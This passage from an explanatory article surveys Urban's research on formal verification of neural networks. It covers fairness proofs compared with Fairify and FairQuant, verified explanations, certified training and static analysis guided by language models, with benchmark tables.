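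| Hidden neurons | Whole space covered | Time | Smallest group covered | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99.9% | 1 h 29 min | 100% | 3 min |
| 80 | 61.4% | 10 h 25 min | 99.96% | 3 min |
| 320 | 24.3% | 9 h 42 min | 99.94% | 4 min |
| 1,280 | no result | over 13 h | 99.95% | 25 min |

Urban and her colleagues conclude that the size of the input space matters more than the size of the network. But the results for the smallest group are less impressive than they look. In the three larger networks, the forward analysis alone settled every part it covered, because everyone in each part got the same classification.

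### Two improvements and an aircraft

Two of Urban's doctoral students worked on the forward analysis. Mazzucato combined several abstract domains so that each could tighten the results of the others, which improved precision by more than 10 per cent. Serge Durand, who also worked with Urban on training networks, used what the abstract domain had already computed to choose better places to divide the input space. This reduced the number of parts by a factor of 10 to 100.

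With both improvements, Urban applied the method to a network from Airbus that estimates an aircraft's braking distance. She proved, for example, that varying the altitude within its expected range does not change the predicted risk of overrunning the runway. Mathematically, this is the same question as whether age affects a credit decision.

### The limits of scale

Urban writes that the method is still limited to networks with few inputs and hundreds of hidden neurons. Other researchers have since built tools for the same property, and their results show how much of this limit was due to Libra's design.

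*Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) uses a logic solver instead of abstract interpretation. It can return two specific people as proof of bias, such as two 89-year-olds who differ only in race and get different classifications. It can also check a stricter requirement, under which two people count as similar even if their ages differ by, say, five years. Biswas and Rajan point out that Libra does neither. The first criticism matters less, because Libra returns whole regions of biased inputs, and if the analysis is exact, any point in such a region leads to such a pair.

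Fairify is not clearly faster than Libra. On five census networks from Libra's experiments, it covered less than 5 per cent of the input space in half an hour. Biswas and Rajan attribute the low coverage to differences in the property, the configuration and the experimental set-up.

FairQuant is a more serious rival. Kim, Wang and Wang (2024), in *FairQuant*, say that Libra needs several hours for a network of 20 hidden neurons, even with several processors. Their tool runs two forward analyses side by side, one for each value of the sensitive feature, and cuts the input space further wherever the comparison is inconclusive. It has no expensive backward analysis with polyhedra. They tested it on the same five network layouts:

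| Hidden neurons | Libra: share covered | Time | FairQuant: share proved fair | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 56 min | 66.5% | 11 s |
| 12 | 99.1% | 1 h 14 min | 91.1% | 3.5 s |
| 20 | 89.3% | over 13 h | 87.7% | 5 s |
| 40 | 37.2% | 11 h 32 min | 58.0% | 36 s |
| 45 | 49.6% | 3 h 23 min | 70.8% | 0.9 s |

The two percentages measure different things, since Libra's includes regions where it found bias. FairQuant's networks had 13 inputs instead of 23, and the tool compares only two values of the sensitive feature, so it has to reduce age to two categories. But these differences probably don't explain why one tool takes hours and the other seconds. Libra keeps an advantage only on the smallest networks, where it can describe the biased regions exactly while FairQuant leaves part of the space undecided.

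FairQuant also analysed a network with 10,000 hidden neurons but only six inputs in 101 seconds, proving it fair for 97.6 per cent of the input space and unfair for the rest. On a census network with 200 hidden neurons and 13 inputs, it left 75 per cent of the space undecided. This fits Urban's finding that the input space is the main obstacle. Biswas and Rajan expect images and text, which have far more inputs than a credit form, to need a different approach.

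### What this kind of fairness misses

If a lender deletes race from its data, its network automatically passes the test for race, because there is no race input to change. The network can still use applicants' ZIP codes, which may reveal their race. Urban and colleagues respond that the user can declare the ZIP code sensitive, and Libra will then check whether it affects the decision. This helps only if someone already suspects the ZIP code. The check may also be too strict, since a lender can have legitimate reasons to consider where people live.

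Dependency fairness also does not constrain how groups fare overall. A network that uses only income satisfies it for race, even if it rejects far more applicants from a poorer group. A network that rejects everyone also satisfies it. Kim and colleagues treat similar outcomes for different groups as a separate property, group fairness, which other researchers verify with probabilistic methods.

Sometimes a system is biased because of what it predicts. Urban and her colleagues mention a commercial algorithm, widely used in US health care, that measured patients' health needs by their health costs. It wrongly rated Black patients as healthier than other patients who were equally sick. Changing only a patient's recorded race would not reveal this mistake, because a network could predict costs without using race and still underestimate how sick Black patients were.

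## Explanations, training and language models

Researchers also try to prove properties of machine learning besides fairness. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) surveys the whole field, using aircraft software as its standard. The certification rules for that software have allowed sound formal methods since the 2010s, and the tools are mature. Astrée, for example, can check programs of a few million lines.

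In 2021, Urban and Miné described research on verifying machine learning as extremely limited but growing fast. Most methods applied to neural networks that were already trained. Few dealt with training itself or with preparing data, which Urban and Miné called "critical but often neglected".

Research on trained networks also concentrated on robustness, the requirement that specified changes to an input do not change a model's output. Making a photo of a husky slightly darker should not lead the model to label it a wolf. In her habilitation, Urban writes that she was confronted with the "inadequacy" of robust predictions as a guarantee of trustworthiness in practice during a project with the Japanese company Fujitsu. A network that recognises huskies by the background of the photo may pass every robustness test and still misclassify a husky photographed somewhere else.

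Urban and her partners at Fujitsu therefore turned from robust predictions to robust explanations. An explanation here identifies the inputs that matter to a prediction, such as certain pixels of an image.

### Keeping attention on the subject

A common way to explain an image's classification is a saliency map, which shows how strongly each pixel affects the score of a class. The map is the gradient of the score, meaning the change in the score per unit of change in each pixel. *Verifying Attention Robustness of Deep Neural Networks against Semantic Perturbations*, by Munakata, Urban and colleagues (2023), presented the first method for proving that such a map stays stable. They call this property attention robustness, but it is unrelated to the attention mechanism in language models.

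An invented image with two pixels shows how it differs from ordinary robustness. Pixel x₁ belongs to the dog and x₂ to the background. The score for "husky" is 2 × max(0, x₁ − 0.4) + x₂, and the score for "wolf" is always 0.1. If x₁ is 0.9 and x₂ is 0.8, the saliency map for "husky" is (2, 1), so the dog matters twice as much as the background. If both pixels are then darkened by 0.6, "husky" still wins by 0.2 to 0.1, but x₁ falls below 0.4 and the map becomes (0, 1), which means the network relies entirely on the background. The map changes when the darkening reaches 0.5, while the prediction stays "husky" until the darkening reaches 0.7.

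Some changes should alter the map. If the image moves two pixels to the left, the map should move with it. Munakata and colleagues therefore compare the actual map with the expected one. Let g(θ, x) be the image x after a change of size θ, let mapⱼ be the saliency map for class j, and let g̃ be the change that the map itself should undergo. The inconsistency is

Σⱼ dist( mapⱼ(g(θ, x)), g̃(θ, mapⱼ(x)) ).

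A range of changes satisfies attention robustness if this sum stays at or below a threshold δ for every θ in the range.

To prove this, the method first adds the image change to the front of the network as extra layers. The input is then θ, which may be only two or three numbers, rather than hundreds of pixels. As in the fairness analysis, the network is a linear formula wherever the pattern of active neurons stays the same, so the saliency map is constant there. For a change in brightness, checking one point is therefore enough to verify the whole region. For a shift, the expected map moves, so the method uses convex optimisation to find the smallest and largest inconsistency.

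For small networks, the method can check every region. For larger ones, it follows only the outermost boundary between success and failure, which is faster but can miss pockets of failure inside that boundary. Munakata and colleagues tested the method on networks trained on popular image collections. One network still classified a handwritten "8" correctly when the image was too dark for a person to read, but the saliency map had collapsed. They also observed that a change disrupting the map is more likely to cause a mistake when combined with another change.

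Attention robustness compares each map only with the map of the original image, so a network can pass the test even if all its maps highlight the background. Someone still has to check that the original map makes sense.

### Measuring importance without data

Urban describes the Fujitsu project as pivotal in steering her towards explanations. Her next paper on the subject was about support vector machines, an older kind of classifier that separates two classes with a boundary placed as far as possible from the nearest training examples. A function called the kernel determines whether the boundary is straight or curved.

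Researchers often measure how much an input matters to such a model by shuffling the input's values across a data set and seeing how much the accuracy falls. The result depends on the data and can mislead if the model is inaccurate. *Abstract Interpretation-based Feature Importance for Support Vector Machines* (2024), by Pal, Ranzato and colleagues, proposed a measure that needs no data. Francesco Ranzato, of the University of Padua, had already worked with Urban on training fair decision trees.

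Their analysis runs the classifier once on all possible inputs together. Instead of a range, it computes a formula of the form

a₀ + a₁ε₁ + … + aₙεₙ + aᵣεᵣ,

where each ε can be anything from −1 to 1. The term aᵢεᵢ records the contribution of input i, and aᵣεᵣ collects all the approximation errors. The importance of input i is the absolute value of aᵢ. In a small example with two inputs and a straight boundary, the analysis returns 0.5ε₁ − ε₂, so the second input is twice as important as the first.

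The formula is exact for straight boundaries. For curved ones, it is guaranteed to cover every score the classifier can produce, but the importance measure ignores the error term, which can hide an input's influence. Suppose the score is x₁² − 0.25 and x₁ ranges from −1 to 1. Only x₁ decides the class, but its importance is zero, because squaring ε₁ leaves only a constant and an error term.

Pal and colleagues tested the measure on data sets from fairness research, using classifiers with straight boundaries and two kinds of curved ones. The measure matched the classifiers' actual stability more closely than shuffling did, whether or not the classifiers were accurate. The comparison somewhat favours the new measure, since shuffling is meant to measure how much an input contributes to accuracy.

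They also used the analysis to check whether similar people get the same classification. The share of people for whom it proves this is a lower bound on the classifier's fairness. A search for pairs of similar people who get different classifications gives an upper bound.

### Explanations with a proof

Neither a saliency map nor an importance score tells a user which inputs could change without affecting the result. De Palma and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, a paper they wrote with Greta Dolcetti for the ECOOP 2026 conference, compute explanations that do. A set E of inputs is a robust explanation of the classification of x if

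class(x′) = class(x) for every x′ that equals x on E and differs from it by at most ε on each other input.

If the inputs in E stay fixed, small changes to all the others cannot alter the classification. The set of all inputs always qualifies as an explanation, so an explanation is useful only if it is small. An explanation is optimal if removing any input from it would break the guarantee.

The standard method starts with all inputs fixed and tries to free them one by one. Each time, a verifier checks whether the classification stays the same under all changes to the new input and those already free. The verifier either proves that it does, finds a counterexample, or runs out of time. Timeouts are common because the number of cases can grow exponentially with the size of the network. After a timeout, the method keeps the input in the explanation, just as it does after a counterexample.

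De Palma and Urban put these undecided inputs in a separate group and let them vary in all later checks. They illustrate the difference with a small nine-input network trained on breast cancer data. Both methods free the first five inputs, find a counterexample for the sixth, and run out of time on the seventh. The standard method then frees the eighth, runs out of time on the ninth, and returns inputs 6, 7 and 9. The new method lets the seventh vary too and finds counterexamples for the eighth and ninth. Its explanation is larger, but it ranks 6, 8 and 9 above 7.

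The ranking is less certain than it looks. The standard method proved that input 8 does not matter as long as 7 stays fixed. When 7 varies, the verifier cannot rule out that 7 alone changes the classification, so a counterexample that also changes 8 does not show that 8 was necessary. De Palma and Urban argue that inputs like 8 are clearly decisive, but this is true only if the undecided inputs could not have changed the result on their own.

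Their algorithm, FaVeX, also saves time in three ways. It tries to free many inputs at once, and switches to single inputs when that stops working. It reuses the division into cases from the previous check. It starts each search for a counterexample from the point that came closest in the last search, varying only the new input. On a network with 100 hidden neurons for recognising traffic signs, these changes cut the average time to 30 seconds, from 477 seconds with the faster of two earlier strategies.

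De Palma and Urban also tested the new definition on much larger networks, using handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photos (CIFAR-10). FaVeX computed both kinds of explanation:

| Neurons | Images | Definition | Pixels in explanation | Pixels with a counterexample | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24,600 | Digits | Standard | 248 | 0 | 45 min |
| 24,600 | Digits | New | 255 | 160 | 10 min |
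| 24,600 | Photos | Standard | 461 | 0 | 2 h 30 min |
| 24,600 | Photos | New | 462 | 210 | 19 min |
| 230,000 | Digits | Standard | 452 | 0 | 3 h 59 min |
| 230,000 | Digits | New | 457 | 207 | 1 h 14 min |
| 230,000 | Photos | Standard | 731 | 0 | 7 h 5 min |
| 230,000 | Photos | New | 733 | 467 | 1 h 49 min |

The figures are averages over ten images for the smaller network and only three for the larger one. Using the new definition is clearly faster, and it yields counterexamples where the standard one yields none. But an explanation that includes 457 of a digit's 784 pixels is hard to use, and even the 207 highlighted pixels cover about a quarter of the image.

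These networks are far larger than the ones Urban's fairness analysis can handle. But an explanation covers only small changes to one image, while a fairness proof covers all possible inputs. Both large networks had also been trained in a way that makes them easier to verify.

### Training with a verifier's bounds

During training, a program adjusts a network to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are. At each step of adversarial training, the program searches for a small change to the image that raises the loss, then trains the network on the changed image. This search, called an attack, may miss the worst possible change, so the loss it finds may be lower than the loss that change would cause.

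Certified training reduces an upper bound on the network's loss. To calculate this bound, it takes the range of values that each pixel could have after a small change and works out the resulting ranges layer by layer, as in the simplest static analyses of programs. Reducing the bound keeps the ranges narrow, which makes robustness easier to prove afterwards but usually makes the network less accurate.

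Urban saw a persistent divide between static analysis and machine learning researchers, so she wanted to find uses for static analysis that the machine learning community would care about. Machine learning researchers mostly judge a network by how well it withstands actual attacks, and they generally believed that certified training made networks worse at this. De Palma, Durand and colleagues tested that belief in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024), which Urban co-wrote with them and with Zakaria Chihani and François Terrier of the French research institute CEA List.

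They concentrated on catastrophic overfitting, a known failure of adversarial training with one-step attacks. These attacks are fast, but a network can learn to resist them while losing nearly all its resistance to stronger attacks. Attacks with five or ten steps avoid this failure but make training slower.

One of the methods in the study, Exp-IBP, combines the loss from an attack with the upper bound from ranges:

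loss = (attack loss)^(1 − α) × (range bound)^α.

With an attack loss of 0.5, a range bound of 8 and α = 0.25, the combined loss is 1. A weighted average with the same α would give 2.375. The difference matters in deep networks, where the range bound can start out very large and dominate an average.

De Palma and colleagues also introduced a faster method, ForwAbs. It passes the size of the allowed change through a copy of the network with every weight replaced by its absolute value. The result is an upper limit on the width of the final ranges, and computing it takes about as long as running the network once.

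Both methods prevented catastrophic overfitting on CIFAR-10. The next table shows the share of test images that a seven-layer network, trained on a long schedule, classified correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. CIFAR-100 is a similar collection with 100 classes instead of ten. The fractions are the largest allowed change to a pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 24/255 | CIFAR-100, 24/255 |
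|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range bound only | 29.4% | 21.7% | 16.7% | 3.8% |
| One-step attack with ForwAbs | 37.9% | 17.6% | 14.4% | 4.3% |
| One-step attack | 37.8% | 7.1% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| Five-step attack | 37.3% | 18.2% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| Ten-step attack | 40.1% | 21.1% | 15.1% | 6.2% |

For the largest changes on CIFAR-10, training on the range bound alone beat even training on the ten-step attack, though its lead at 16/255 is within the margin of error. Simple ranges were also enough to prove almost all of the robustness of the networks trained this way, but none for the networks trained only on attacks.

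The scores are very low, though. A score of 16.7 per cent on CIFAR-10 is not much better than the 10 per cent a network would get by giving every image the same answer, which no attack could change. For smaller changes to the images, and on the harder CIFAR-100, the ten-step attack remained the best choice.

The benefits were also greater in shallow networks than in an 18-layer one, where the range bound before training was more than ten billion times as large. Tuning the networks for the strongest attacks also made them considerably less accurate on ordinary images. De Palma and colleagues conclude that certified training has potential as a defence, but that current methods are severely limited on harder data.

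### SAIF

The SAIF project, whose funding is managed by the French National Research Agency, supported both the work on certified training and FaVeX. Urban calls explanations a major line of research in SAIF, but the project is much broader, and most of its work is not hers.

Researchers at CEA List, one of the partners, contributed PyRAT, a verifier for neural networks, and CAISAR, a platform for specifying and verifying machine learning systems. Inria's list of 32 SAIF publications also includes work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and on proving that agents based on language models coordinate correctly. A few papers, such as one on style in personal narratives, have little obvious connection to safety.

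A separate project, ForML, deals with errors in the explanation tools themselves. Urban and a research institute in Toulouse are using Rocq, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs, to build explanation tools and prove their code correct. This would make it much harder to overlook the kind of bug she found by accident in her termination analyser.

### Taking advice from a language model

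In October 2025, Guannan Wei, Zhuo Zhang and Urban presented *Hallucination-Resilient LLM-Driven Sound and Tunable Static Analysis*, a paper on static analysis guided by a language model, at a workshop in Singapore. Combining language models with sound analysis is ambitious because the models sometimes hallucinate (produce plausible but false statements), whereas a sound analysis must never give a wrong "yes".

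Abstract interpretation makes the combination possible in principle, because some choices in an analysis affect only its precision. One is where to split the input of the program that divides by x² + 1, with x from −3 to 3. If a model suggested splitting it between 1 and 2 instead of at zero, the range computed for the divisor on the lower part would be [−2, 10], which contains zero, so the false alarm would remain. The analysis would still be sound despite the bad suggestion, because every possible input is in one of the two parts.

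Other suggestions are safe to use only after the analysis has checked them. In the program that divides by repeated subtraction, a model might suggest that the counter q never exceeds 10. Another iteration of the loop raises the upper bound to 11, so the analysis rejects the suggestion. With both kinds of suggestion, the model can save work or improve precision, but the proof does not depend on the model being right.

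Soundness would be lost if the model could dismiss warnings by itself, because any real error it misclassified as a false alarm would go unreported.

### Adoption

From 12 to 17 October 2025, Urban and three colleagues ran a seminar for 36 researchers at Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. *Sound Static Program Analysis in Modern Software Engineering*, by Ferrara, Hadarean and colleagues, reports the results. The executive summary, which Urban co-signed, describes sound analysis as indispensable in safety-critical embedded systems but little used in desktop and web applications. Many companies rely on shallow checks of the code's form, which miss serious flaws. The organisers list code generated by machine learning among the new challenges.

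Smaller groups then discussed improvements, and their conclusions are not necessarily Urban's. The group on language models, led by Dolcetti, proposed using them to turn cryptic warnings into plain explanations and to write new analysis rules from descriptions in ordinary language, with people checking the rules. Models could also suggest ways to narrow a computationally demanding analysis, while conventional tools validate the results.

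The group also saw a role for models in sorting likely false alarms from real ones. This is riskier if developers ignore the alarms that a model rejects. The group suggested running several models and looking for agreement. Agreement may raise confidence, but it is not proof, because the models could share the same mistake. In his talk, Patrick Cousot listed the "belief that artificial intelligence will solve all problems" among the lasting difficulties for his field.

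Michael Schwarz of the National University of Singapore led a group on using static analysis while people are still writing a program. Analysers would have to update their results quickly after each small change. Developers could suggest bounds for variables, and the analysis could try these before extrapolating to infinity. Researchers would have to study users to find out whether this helps, but the group noted that few people have experience in both user studies and sound static analysis.
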